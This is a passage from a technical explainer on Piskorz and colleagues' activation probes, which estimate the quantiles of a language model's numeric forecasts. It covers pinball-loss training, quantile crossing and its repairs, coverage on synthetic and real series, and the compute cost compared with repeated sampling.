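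The study's five models are all small and open, with at most eight billion parameters each, and newer models have replaced several of them. The probe needs a model's activations, which outside researchers cannot get for closed models, so these results don't show whether it would work equally well on the largest current systems.

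## Learning several quantiles at once

A probe that estimates only the median doesn't measure spread. The simplest extension would be to also predict a standard deviation and assume the model's answers are normally distributed. Piskorz and colleagues rejected this because a language model's answers can form several clusters and may not follow any standard distribution.

For example, a model might write a number between 12.5 and 13.5 half of the time and a number between 17.5 and 18.5 the other half, with all values in each range equally likely. The mean is 15.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.5. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation peaks at 15.5, which the model never writes, and puts about 57% of its probability in the empty gap between 13.5 and 17.5. Lopsided answers cause a milder problem, because a normal distribution's intervals extend equally far on both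 sides of the centre.

More flexible formulas exist. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (Dubey, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) estimates the errors of neural networks that approximate slow calculations in particle physics. For errors that are not normal, it mentions mixtures of normal distributions and the Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails. A mixture of two normals would describe the two clusters quite well, so the argument against a single normal is stronger than the argument against formulas in general. But using a mixture requires choosing the number of clusters before seeing the answers, which isn't necessary with quantiles.

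### The pinball loss

To train a probe on quantiles, one needs an error measure that is smallest, on average, at the chosen quantile. The pinball loss has this property. For a level τ, a prediction q and one sampled answer y, it is

τ(y − q) if y is at least q, and
(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is less than q.

At τ = 0.75, the loss is 0.75 for a prediction one unit too low and 0.25 for one a unit too high. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, whether the prediction is too low or too high.

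The proof takes only a few lines. Let F(q) be the share of answers below q, and assume for simplicity that no single value has a probability of its own. Now raise q by a tiny amount d. The loss grows by (1 − τ)d for every answer below q and shrinks by τd for every answer above it, so the expected loss changes by

F(q)(1 − τ)d − (1 − F(q))τd = (F(q) − τ)d.

Raising q reduces the loss while F(q) is less than τ and increases it once F(q) is greater than τ, so the loss is smallest at the τ-quantile, where F(q) = τ. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that also covers lists of samples. In that version, the loss is smallest at any q for which the share of samples strictly below q is at most τ and the share at or below q is at least τ.

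With the samples 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 and τ = 0.75, the losses for three possible predictions are:

| Prediction | Sample 2 | Sample 4 | Sample 6 | Sample 8 | Sample 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

When the prediction is between 6 and 8, three of the five samples lie below it, so the average loss changes by 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15 per unit. Between 8 and 20, four lie below it and the loss changes by +0.05 per unit, so the best prediction is 8. It would still be 8 if the largest sample were 200, because only the number of samples on each side matters. The mean, which minimises squared error, would rise from 8 to 44.

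Sometimes more than one value minimizes the loss. In the example with two clusters, exactly half of the answers lie below any number between 13.5 and 17.5, so at τ = 0.5 the loss is the same throughout that range, and a probe that returns 14 as the median does as well as one that returns 17.

A probe also has to learn from many series at once. If it can't distinguish the activations of two series, it minimizes the loss by predicting the quantiles of their combined answers. For example, the answers to one series might lie between 10 and 11, and the answers to the other, equally common series between 12 and 13. The probe then does best by returning quantiles that cover the range from 10 to 13 for both. Its intervals are too wide for each series, although they contain the right share of all the answers.

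### The training objective

Piskorz and colleagues chose seven levels: 0.025, 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 and 0.975. These give the median, the IQR, a 90% interval and a 95% interval. Each level has its own magnitude classifier and its own value regressor, and all of them take the same vector of activations as input. Training minimises

total loss = sum over the seven levels of (classification loss + β × value loss).

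The classification loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct order of magnitude. The correct order is that of the empirical quantile of the series' 100 samples. If the empirical 0.95 quantile is 14.5, the correct order is 1. A classifier that gives this order a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3.

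The value loss is the average pinball loss over the 100 samples, each divided by the empirical quantile's power of ten. In the same example, the samples 13.4 and 14.9 become 1.34 and 1.49, and the regressor's output should be about 1.45. Dividing all the samples by 10 also divides their quantiles by 10, so the scaling does not change which quantile the regressor learns.

The scale can differ between quantile levels of the same series. For answers around zero, the 0.05 quantile might be −0.4, the median 0.02 and the 0.95 quantile 0.5. Training then multiplies the samples by 100 for the median and by 10 for the other two levels. A sample of 0.5 becomes 50 for the median's regressor, although its correct output is 2. Such samples would dominate training with squared error, but they do no harm with the pinball loss, because a distant sample produces no larger a gradient than a nearby one on the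 same side of the prediction.

A simpler approach would be to use the empirical quantile itself as the target. Zhu and colleagues show that this makes the pinball loss biased. At level 0.975, the loss is smallest at the 0.975 quantile of whatever targets it receives. Empirical quantiles vary around the true quantile because of sampling noise, so the network learns a value near the top of that variation. The bias is approximately

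z(τ) × standard error of the empirical quantile,

where z(τ) is the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution. For 100 samples from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the bias at level 0.975 is about 1.96 × 0.27σ ≈ 0.52σ, which moves the upper end of the 95% interval from 1.96σ to about 2.5σ. The lower end moves outwards by the same amount, and the median is not affected.

Zhu and colleagues also tested this on Airbnb rental prices, using a fine-tuned language model and as few as four observed prices per listing. Relative to the median price, the 95% intervals were about 43 times as wide when they applied the pinball loss to empirical quantiles as when they used the absolute error. They trained on the logarithms of the prices, which can magnify such a difference. Piskorz and colleagues avoid the bias by applying the pinball loss to individual samples and using the empirical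 quantile only to set the scale and the correct order of magnitude.

The weights of the two losses are less clear. The paper's list of settings gives β as 50, but it also gives the classification loss a weight of 100, which is missing from the printed formula. The value loss counts 50 times as much as the classification loss under the printed formula, but only half as much if both weights are applied. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code.

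Piskorz and colleagues trained the classifiers and regressors together. Training the classifiers first had worked better for single statistics but brought no significant improvement here. Despite the joint training, the objective has no term that connects one quantile level with another. When estimating the computation required, they treated the seven levels as seven separate models.

### From seven quantiles to a distribution

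Suppose that the probe returns these quantiles for the series "12.1, 12.4, 12.9,":

| Level | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 12.6 | 12.8 | 13.1 | 13.3 | 13.6 | 14.5 | 14.7 |

Joining neighbouring points with straight lines turns them into a coarse distribution function. For a level α between two predicted levels a and b, the estimate is

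Q(α) = Q(a) + (Q(b) − Q(a)) × (α − a)/(b − a).

The 0.9 quantile, for example, is 13.6 + 0.9 × 0.15/0.20 ≈ 14.3. Interpolation can also estimate the share of answers at or below a given value. Since 14.0 is four ninths of the way from 13.6 to 14.5, about 0.75 + 0.20 × 4/9 ≈ 84% of the answers should be at most 14.0. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for predicting entries in tables, uses the same interpolation.

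A probe trained on seven quantile levels can't provide an eighth without interpolation. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) describes this as a general drawback of training on chosen levels, since adding a level usually requires retraining. The paper's forecasting network instead learns the whole quantile function as a spline, a curve made of connected pieces.

The straight lines assume that the answers are evenly spread between neighbouring quantiles. For the model with two clusters, the seven quantiles are 12.55, 12.6, 13.0, 13.5, 18.0, 18.4 and 18.45, taking the lowest possible median. The interpolation spreads a quarter of the answers evenly between 13.5 and 18.0, which puts about 22% of all answers in the gap between the clusters, where there are none. If the probe returns 15.5 as the median, which has the same pinball loss, the interpolation puts 40% in the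 gap.

A cleverer way of joining the points would not solve this, because another model could spread a quarter of its answers evenly between 13.5 and 18.0 and have the same seven quantiles. The quantiles show that the spread is large, but not whether the middle of the range is empty. The IQR of 5.0 could lead a user to expect answers around 15 or 16.

Predicting more quantile levels would help. Zhu and colleagues predict 99 quantiles, at levels from 0.01 to 0.99, so only 1% of the distribution lies between neighbouring quantiles. In the example, the quantiles at 0.50 and 0.51 would be 13.5 and 17.52, and interpolation would put only about 1% of the answers in the gap. However, the design of Piskorz and colleagues needs another classifier and another regressor for each added level.

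The seven quantiles don't show how extreme the 5% of answers outside the outermost two are, so they don't determine the mean. For example, if a model leaves out the decimal point in 2% of its answers and writes 148 instead of 14.8, the mean rises by about 2.7, but all seven quantiles can stay the same.

*TabICLv2* fills in the tails with a formula. Below the lowest predicted level, it uses

Q(α) = β ln(α) + c,

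where β is positive and c makes the curve join the lowest predicted quantile. (This β has nothing to do with the weight in the training objective.) The upper tail also follows an exponential model. This is reasonable for distributions such as the normal, whose tails fall off quickly. It would not predict a separate group of answers ten times too large. Drawing 100 samples would probably reveal such a group, since about two of them would belong to it.

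### Quantiles in the wrong order

A probe that learns several quantiles at once can predict a 0.25 quantile greater than the median, which is impossible in a true distribution. Statisticians call this quantile crossing. It can happen because a different part of the probe estimates each quantile, and each estimate has its own error. *A Review on Quantile Regression for Stochastic Computer Experiments* (2019) describes crossing as a well-known problem and warns that none of the methods it reviews is immune.

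Piskorz and colleagues don't describe any constraint on the order of the quantiles or report how often they cross. In their design, predicted quantiles can cross near powers of ten. In the earlier example of a median of 10.1, the classifier spread its probability over more than one order of magnitude, and the prediction was 9.64. If the regressor and classifier for the 0.25 level correctly predict 9.8, the predicted lower quartile is above the predicted median.

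Crossing is most likely where the true quantiles are close together compared with the probe's errors, as in series with a narrow spread and at the outermost pairs of levels. In a normal distribution, for example, the 0.95 and 0.975 quantiles are only about 0.3σ apart, while the median and the 0.75 quantile are about 0.7σ apart. The errors at different levels are probably positively correlated, because all the predictions use the same activations, and this correlation makes crossing less frequent than it would be if the errors were independent.

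*Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) reports an extreme case. It used 750 series of forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths, made by 15 teams for 50 US states, and applied a procedure that corrects forecasts as new data arrive. When each quantile was corrected separately, at least one pair crossed at 87% of the time steps on average. A probe is a different kind of method, so its quantiles may cross at a different rate, but crossing can be common when nothing links the levels.

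If the predicted 0.75 quantile crosses below the 0.25 quantile, the IQR is negative and the interval between them contains no answers. A distribution function that passes through the crossed points would give some ranges a negative probability. Quantiles taken from one set of samples don't cross. *Forecasting Emerges from Auto-Regressive Pretraining* reports that forecasts taken directly from a model's probabilities for output tokens also avoid crossing.

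#### Sorting the predictions

The easiest repair is to sort the predicted quantiles and assign them to the levels in increasing order. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007) call this rearrangement in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*. Suppose the true quantiles at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 13.1, 13.3 and 13.6, and the probe predicts 13.5, 13.3 and 13.6. Sorting the predictions gives 13.3, 13.5 and 13.6, which reduces the sum of squared errors from 0.16 to 0.08.

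Sorting can never increase this sum. Take two true quantiles a < b and two predictions in the wrong order, p for a and r for b, with p > r. Swapping the predictions reduces the sum of the squared errors by

(p − a)² + (r − b)² − (r − a)² − (p − b)² = 2(p − r)(b − a),

which is always positive. Sorting amounts to a series of such swaps. A single prediction can still get worse, however. In the example, the median was exactly right before sorting and is 0.2 too high afterwards.

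Chernozhukov and colleagues prove a more general result for whole quantile curves. They compute the sorted curve from a fine set of evenly spaced levels, whereas the seven levels here are coarse and unevenly spaced. The swapping argument still applies to the seven predictions, but it does not guarantee that the curve interpolated between them will be closer to the true one.

Another method, which statisticians call isotonization, replaces crossed predictions with their average. In the example, this gives 13.4 for both of the first two levels and a sum of squared errors of 0.10, slightly worse than sorting. It also makes the two quantiles equal, as if a quarter of the answers were exactly 13.4. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that sorting performed significantly better than isotonization in a simulation based on veterans' earnings data. They expect the same result wherever the quantile curve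 is steep.

Sorting puts the predicted quantiles in order but doesn't fix what made them cross. Chernozhukov and colleagues distinguish crossing caused by estimation error from crossing that occurs because the model is too simple to represent the true quantiles, and they recommend a richer model in the second case. It would therefore be useful to count a probe's crossings before sorting.

#### Predicting non-negative steps

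The other repair changes the network so that crossing is impossible. The network predicts the lowest quantile and then the distance from each quantile to the next, with no distance allowed to be negative. Adding up the distances gives the quantiles. For the series "12.1, 12.4, 12.9,", it could start at 12.6 and predict the steps 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, which lead to

12.6, 12.8, 13.1, 13.3, 13.6, 14.5, 14.7.

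*Probabilistic wind power forecasting resilient to missing values* (2023) prevents negative steps by replacing any negative raw output of the network with zero. If the raw output for the third step were −0.1 instead of 0.2, the step would become zero, the median would equal the 0.25 quantile at 13.1, and all the higher quantiles would be 0.2 lower. An error in one step therefore affects every quantile after it, which is a weakness of the method. *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same construction to predict the rewards of a program that learns by trial and error, and connects the resulting quantiles with straight lines.

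A weaker option is to add a penalty to the training loss whenever a lower quantile exceeds a higher one, as *Deep Non-Crossing Quantiles through the Partial Derivative* (2022) discusses. This discourages crossing but doesn't rule it out.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two main repairs on the Airbnb prices, using a language model with four billion parameters and eight similar listings in each prompt. The first column gives the average percentage error of the predicted quantiles, and the second gives the width of the 95% intervals relative to the median price.

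| Method | Error of the quantiles | Relative width |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 26.55% | 3.55 |
| Sorting | 26.35% | 3.55 |
| Non-negative steps | 26.51% | 7.16 |

Sorting gave the lowest error and left the width unchanged. The non-negative steps doubled the width but gave the best score on a measure of the whole distribution. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the doubling, but it may happen because their model adds up 98 steps, so small overestimates accumulate. The effect might be smaller in a quantile probe with only six steps.

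Sorting would also be easier to add to the existing probe, because it requires no new training. Non-negative steps would need a different design, with a separate magnitude classifier and value regressor for each step, because the distance between two quantiles can range from a few thousandths to several thousand. The probe could still average three candidates, since a weighted average of non-negative steps is never negative.

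## How closely the predicted intervals match the model's samples

Piskorz and colleagues tested the quantile probe mainly on synthetic series designed to make the language model more certain about some than others. Each series starts from one of seven functions: a sine wave, a sine wave on a slowly rising line, a wave that peaks in the centre and fades on both sides, a wave whose swings grow towards both ends, the product of two sine waves, a short burst of fast oscillation, and random numbers between −1 and 1. The researchers varied the speed of the oscillation and added normally distributed noise with a variance of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. The highest variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.32, compared with a sine wave that ranges from −1 to 1.

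The researchers then stretched each curve and moved it up or down by random amounts. The limit on these amounts, which was 1, 10, 1,000 or 10,000, is the scale of the data. The length of a series, from 3 to 40 values, also affects the uncertainty. A good forecaster should have little doubt about the next value after seeing 40 values of a noiseless sine wave, but many continuations are plausible after three noisy values.

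The final datasets have about 18,000, 30,000, 48,000 and 60,000 series for the four scales, and a tenth of each is test data. To balance them, the researchers pooled all the series, grouped them by the size of the language model's median answer and capped each group at 12,000 series. The dataset for scale 10,000 therefore also contains many series with answers below 1. Because the datasets overlap, the results at the four scales are not independent.

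### Predicted and sampled IQR

The most direct test of whether the probe recovers the spread compares the IQR it predicts for each series with the IQR of the model's 100 samples. Large numbers usually have large spreads, so even a crude probe would do well on raw IQRs. Piskorz and colleagues therefore divided the predicted IQR by the predicted median and the sampled IQR by the sampled median. They report a strong correlation between the two, with most points close to the line where the ratios are equal.

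This test looks at individual series, so a probe that predicts the same relative spread for all of them would fail it. But the division introduces a new problem, which the paper does not discuss. The probe estimates medians well, so both IQRs are divided by nearly the same number, and that alone makes the ratios similar. Imagine a probe that predicts every median perfectly but always gives an IQR of 0.2:

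| Series | Median | Sampled IQR | Sampled ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.3 | 15 | 10 |

The ratios agree fairly well, even though this probe has no information about the spread. It is unclear how much of the reported correlation has this cause. Medians close to zero also make the probe look less accurate, because a small error in the median then changes the ratio a lot. It would be more informative to compare the predicted and sampled IQRs among series with similar medians, or to divide both IQRs by the same independent quantity, such as the standard deviation of the input series.

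### Coverage of the model's samples

For the second test, Piskorz and colleagues calculated the share of the 100 samples for each test series that fell inside the predicted interval, then averaged the shares over all series. This measures coverage of the language model's own answers, not of the true next values. Its advantage over comparing quantiles directly is that the count is unbiased even where 100 samples are too few to locate an outer quantile precisely.

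The table gives the results, in percent, for Llama-2-7B and Phi-3.5-mini.

| Scale | Llama-2-7B, 50% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval | Phi-3.5-mini, 50% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 49.9 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| 10 | 52.7 | 91.3 | 96.1 | 50.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 |
| 1,000 | 51.4 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 47.6 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| 10,000 | 48.2 | 90.5 | 95.4 | 47.3 | 87.3 | 93.8 |

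Results for Llama-3-8B were similar to those for Llama-2-7B. The predicted 90% intervals contained between 90.4% and 91.8% of the model's samples, and at scale 10 the 50% intervals contained 53.8%.

All these figures are close to their targets. The 90% intervals are slightly too wide on average for the two Llama models and slightly too narrow for Phi-3.5-mini, where they miss 12.7% of the samples at scale 10,000 instead of 10%. Most of these deviations are several times the standard errors in the paper, so they are probably real, but the difference between an interval that contains 91% of the answers and one that contains 90% would matter to few users.

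### What the average hides

Good average coverage is weaker evidence than it seems, because training with the pinball loss almost guarantees it. If the network raises its output for every series by a tiny amount d, the average loss changes by

(average F − τ) × d,

where F is again the share of a series' answers below the prediction. Training can therefore reduce the loss until, on average, a share τ of the answers lies below the predicted τ-quantile. This is true even if the probe can't tell a series with widely spread answers from one with narrowly spread answers. In practice the match is not exact, since training stops early and the probe averages over three orders of magnitude when it makes a prediction.

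Suppose the model's answers are spread evenly between 13 and 14 for half of the series, and between 12.5 and 14.5 for the other half. The correct 90% intervals are 13.05 to 13.95 and 12.6 to 14.4. A probe that can't distinguish the two kinds of series will learn the 5% and 95% quantiles of all the answers combined, which are 12.7 and 14.3. This interval contains 100% of the answers for the narrow series and 80% for the wide ones, which averages to exactly 90%.

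In a thesis on uncertainty in regression, Dheur distinguishes average coverage from conditional coverage, which has to hold for particular inputs. Someone who uses a probe to decide which forecasts to trust needs conditional coverage. The probe in the example returns the same interval for every series, so its intervals are useless for deciding which forecasts to trust.

The good averages rule out some failures. A probe that had memorised its training samples could have produced intervals much too narrow for new series. That did not happen on the test data, although this check is less strict because the training and test series overlap.

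#### A rough estimate of the variation

Piskorz and colleagues do not report how much coverage varies from series to series, but their standard errors give an indication. For Llama-2-7B's 90% intervals at scale 1, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. The paper doesn't explain how they calculated it. The usual method is to take the standard deviation of coverage across the series and divide it by the square root of the number of series. There are about 1,800 test series, so this would imply a standard deviation of

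0.3 × sqrt(1,800) ≈ 13 percentage points.

Some variation is unavoidable with only 100 samples per series. Even if every interval contained exactly 90% of the model's answers, measured coverage would have a standard deviation of

sqrt(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. The rest would have to come from intervals that are too wide or too narrow for their series. For instance, coverage of 97% for four fifths of the series and 66% for the remaining fifth gives an average of about 91% and a standard deviation of about 12 points. In the example with the narrow and wide series, the standard deviation is 10 points, so the real probe's coverage may vary even more than that.

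All of this depends on a guess about the standard errors, and the calculation can't show which series have poor intervals. But if the guess is right, a user can't assume that a particular 90% interval contains close to 90% of the model's answers.

### Errors in the quantiles themselves

The paper also reports the mean absolute error between the predicted quantiles and the quantiles of the 100 samples. The errors below are for Llama-2-7B, in the units of the series.

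| Scale | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.12 | 2.16 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 1.91 | 3.26 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 62 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 46 | 116 |
| 10,000 | 843 | 380 | 120 | 100 | 119 | 483 | 1,172 |

An average error of 0.6 at each end of the 95% interval is large at scale 1, where the medians lie between −1 and 1. The errors at the quartiles, which determine the IQR, are about three times the error at the median. Sampling noise can't easily explain that difference, because for a normal distribution the noise is nearly the same at the quartiles as at the median.

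The rows for the larger scales are harder to interpret. About 12,000 of the 60,000 series in the largest dataset have median answers above 1,000, and errors on these series probably make up most of the average error. An error of 100 at the median may be a small percentage of an answer that large, but the table doesn't show the errors on smaller numbers in the same dataset.

The 95% intervals contain 95.5% of the samples even though both ends are far off, perhaps partly because coverage hardly changes when an interval is too wide. Only 2.5% of the answers lie above the true 0.975 quantile, so setting the upper end too high adds at most 2.5 percentage points, however large the error. If the model's answers to a smooth sine wave all lie between 0.40 and 0.45, an interval from −0.2 to 1.05 contains them all, but its ends are each off by 0.6 and it badly overstates the model's uncertainty. A moderate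 number of such intervals, together with some that are slightly too narrow, could produce the reported coverage.

A more favourable explanation is that a few series with heavy tails inflate the average error. Suppose that 96 of the 100 samples for a series are close to 0 and four are 20, perhaps because the model sometimes writes an extra digit before the decimal point. The mean is 0.8, so the series passes the filter for scale 1, and the 0.975 quantile is 20. If the probe predicts 1 for this quantile, it is off by 19. One such series in every 40 would add 19/40 ≈ 0.48 to the average error, and an average error of only about 0.13 on the other 39 would bring the overall average to 0.60. The interval would still contain nearly 95% of the samples in the unusual series, because only four of them lie above its upper end.

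The published averages fit both explanations. The median of the absolute errors would help distinguish them, since one extreme series in 40 hardly affects a median. Dividing each error by the IQR of the series' samples would also help, because an error of 0.6 is large when the IQR is 0.05 and small when it is 5.

### Tests that would settle it

A histogram of coverage per series would be the simplest addition. If most 90% intervals contained between 85% and 95% of their samples, that would show that the good average does not come from intervals that are too wide for some series and too narrow for others. The noise from 100 samples is small enough for this check.

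Coverage can't replace a measure of width, however. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2022), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, ask that intervals reach their stated coverage without being overly conservative, which means wider than necessary. Statisticians often combine the two requirements in the interval score. For a 90% interval and a single sample, it is

width of the interval + 20 × distance from the sample to the interval,

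where the distance is zero if the sample lies inside. Lower scores are better. The factor of 20 is 2 divided by 0.1, the share of answers that should fall outside, and with this factor the true 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles have the lowest average score.

In the example with the narrow and wide series, the correct intervals have an average score of about 1.43. The single interval from 12.7 to 14.3 scores 1.80, although both choices cover 90% on average:

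| Intervals | Score, narrow series | Score, wide series | Average score | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for each series | 0.95 | 1.90 | 1.43 | 90% |
| 12.7 to 14.3 for both | 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 90% |

For a 90% interval, the score is 20 times the sum of the pinball losses at its two ends, so anyone with the trained probe and the test samples could calculate it without running the language model again. Each series' scores would need to be divided by its typical spread, or the series with the largest numbers would dominate. The scores would also need a baseline, such as a probe that predicts the same relative spread for every series.

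### Series of other lengths

To test whether a probe works on series lengths it wasn't trained on, Piskorz and colleagues trained one probe on series of 3 to 40 values and another on series of 10 to 20 values, both at scale 1. They tested both on series shorter than 10 and longer than 20. Both had reasonable average coverage, but the probe trained on the narrower range deviated slightly more from the targets, especially at lengths far from that range.

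The restricted probe probably also had less training data, since only five of the twelve lengths lie between 10 and 20 and the paper does not mention any adjustment for this. Some of the difference may therefore come from the number of training series rather than their length. Either way, the effect was small, and training on a wide range of lengths is an easy precaution.

### Real data

The problems were larger with real time series. Piskorz and colleagues took about 45,000 sequences from 31 datasets in two public collections, Darts and Monash. The datasets cover air passengers, US births, milk production, sunspots and heart rates, among other subjects. The researchers prepared the sequences and sampled the language model's answers in much the same way as for the synthetic data.

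They compared three ways of training the probe:

| Training data | Test data | Samples inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the sequences from all 31 datasets | Other sequences from the same datasets | 88.5% |
| About four fifths of the datasets | The remaining datasets | 82.1% |
| Synthetic series of all four scales | Real series | 67.7% |

For the second row, the researchers split the datasets into five groups and trained five probes, leaving out a different group each time. They then tested each probe on the group left out of its training.

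When the training data includes all datasets, coverage is almost as good as on synthetic series. As with the synthetic data, though, test pieces can overlap with training pieces from the same original series, which makes the test easier. The 88.5% coverage therefore applies to new stretches of series already seen in training.

The decline on new datasets, which Piskorz and colleagues call slight, seems more serious when measured by the samples outside the intervals. On these datasets, 17.9% of the samples fall outside the 90% intervals, nearly twice the expected 10%. The 95% intervals contain 89.4% of the samples, and the 50% intervals contain 43.4%. A user who needs a 90% interval for a new kind of data would, on average, do better with the one labelled 95%, but that would not fix intervals that are wrong for particular series. Recalibration, which adjusts the intervals with fresh data,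 is a more systematic remedy.

The probe trained on synthetic series predicted intervals that left out almost a third of the language model's samples, though it did well on some datasets. Its predicted medians were close to the medians of the samples on some datasets and very far from them on others.

Unlike the tests on synthetic data, the two tests with new datasets are hard to pass without useful information about individual series, because the pinball loss ensures good average coverage only for data similar to the training data. The coverage of 82.1% is fairly close to 90%, which is some evidence that the probe learns a relation between activations and quantiles that holds beyond its training data. The evidence would be stronger if the probe were compared with a predictor given only the numbers in the series.

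### Numbers too large for the probe

The probe transfers poorly from synthetic data partly because of its design. For the combined synthetic data, its classifier covers orders of magnitude only up to 4, but the language model's answers on the real datasets range from about 10⁻³ to 10¹³.

Suppose the correct median for a real series is 2 × 10¹³. The probe multiplies the output of its value regressor by at most 10⁴. In training, that output was normally between 1 and 10, so the largest prediction would be about 10⁵. To predict the correct median, the regressor would have to return 2 × 10⁹. In practice, all seven predicted quantiles will be far too small and the intervals will contain none of the model's answers, even if the activations represent the number perfectly.

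Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the range of values is the main reason why transfer fails on some datasets, but they don't report how many sequences fall outside the probe's range. A simple calculation shows how many it would take. If coverage were zero for those sequences and 90% for all others, an average of 67.7% would require a share s with

90% × (1 − s) = 67.7%, so s ≈ 0.25.

About a quarter of the real sequences would have to be out of range. If fewer are, the probe must also have produced poor intervals for numbers of familiar size.

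The standard error for the synthetic probe is 0.4 percentage points, more than for either of the others. If the researchers tested this probe on the same 9,000 or so held-out sequences as the first one, and calculated the standard error across sequences, coverage would have a standard deviation of about 38 points. If 25% of the intervals had zero coverage and the other 75% had 90% coverage, the standard deviation would be 39 points. The test data may have been different, and many other mixtures would fit, but the figure suggests that many intervals failed almost completely while others worked. Reporting coverage separately for real series with answers between 0.001 and 10,000 would show how much of the loss is due to magnitude alone.

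The same limitation can affect a probe trained on real data. If only one dataset contains numbers around 10¹³ and that dataset is left out of training, the classifier never learns to predict that order of magnitude. Adding a class for it does not help, because the classifier needs examples to learn when to choose it. One could train on synthetic series with much larger values, or rescale every series before giving it to the language model. Rescaling would keep the answers within the probe's range, but changing the input would also change the predictive distribution that the probe has to match.

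### Other language models

Piskorz and colleagues trained a new probe for each language model and did not transfer probes between models. They list the need to retrain for a different architecture or tokenizer as a limitation. Two models may represent the same property in different directions of their activation vectors, so weights that extract it from one model may not work on the other, even if the vectors have the same length. The probe's target can also differ, because two models can give different distributions of answers to the same series.

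The good coverage for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini therefore shows that the training procedure works for several models, not that a single probe does. As a next step, the researchers propose a universal probe that would work for a given language model across many tasks and domains. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new data, leaves its activations the same size, so an old probe will still produce quantiles for it, but the study did not test whether they would be accurate.

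## What a probe costs compared with repeated sampling

Piskorz and colleagues compared the cost of the probe with that of repeated sampling, both in arithmetic operations and in seconds.

### Counting operations

For each token, a language model uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations. Piskorz and colleagues count five tokens for a five-digit number, which gives

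5 × 14 billion = 70 billion operations per sample

and 7 trillion for 100 samples. For the probe, they count one operation per weight, with up to nine orders of magnitude:

classifier: 32,768 × 512 + 512 × 9 ≈ 17 million
value regressor: 32,768 × 512 + 512 × 1 ≈ 17 million.

Each statistic therefore takes about 34 million operations. The paper gives 234 million for seven quantiles, slightly less than 7 × 34 million because of rounding. By this count, one sample takes about 300 times as many operations as all seven quantiles, and 100 samples take about 30,000 times as many.

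The count slightly favours the probe because it includes both multiplications and additions for the language model but only one operation per weight for the probe. It also omits the repeated runs of the regressor, one for each order of magnitude. Correcting both, and assuming that the software repeats the whole calculation nine times, raises the total for seven quantiles to about 2.3 billion operations, which is still only a sixth of what the language model needs for one token.

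The pass over the input takes much more compute. The paper leaves it out because both methods need it, but it is still part of the compute required for a forecast. With digit-by-digit tokenization, a series of 20 values with four decimals has roughly 150 tokens, so the pass takes about 2.1 trillion operations.

| Method | Pass over the input | After the pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, seven quantiles | 2.1 trillion | 0.0002 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
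| One sample | 2.1 trillion | 0.07 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| 100 samples | 2.1 trillion | 7 trillion | 9.1 trillion |

Measured this way, the probe needs about a quarter of the operations of 100 samples and saves only 3% compared with one sample.

### Times on an H100

The measured times show a much larger saving. Piskorz and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on an H100, a data-centre processor made by NVIDIA, and averaged over 100 series of 20 values each. The probe took 0.034 seconds, including the pass over the input. Sampling took:

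| Samples | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 1.59 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.83 | 2.35 | 3.28 |

One sample took about 47 times as long as the probe, and 100 samples took about 96 times as long as the probe. The probe in this test predicted only a median, but adding six more pairs of small networks to predict other quantiles should take well under a millisecond more.

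A hundred samples took only about twice as long as one, because the software generates them together in a batch. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that the processor has to read all the model's weights from memory to generate a token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. One reading of the weights can serve every answer in the batch. On Google's TPU v5e chip, the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only when the batch exceeds about 240 tokens.

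Drawing fewer samples therefore saves little time, since 20 samples still take more than half as long as 100. So the time the probe saves in this test comes mostly from skipping generation altogether, and much less from not having to draw many samples.

### Is the model slow, or the code?

Whether generation has to take 1.59 seconds is another matter. *How To Scale Your Model* gives a formula for the shortest possible time per generated token:

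minimum time = (batch size × cache size + size of the weights) / memory bandwidth.

The cache holds intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so the model does not have to process them again. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* uses the same kind of calculation, dividing the 80 GB of memory on one version of the H100 by a bandwidth of 3.3 TB per second to get about 24 milliseconds per token.

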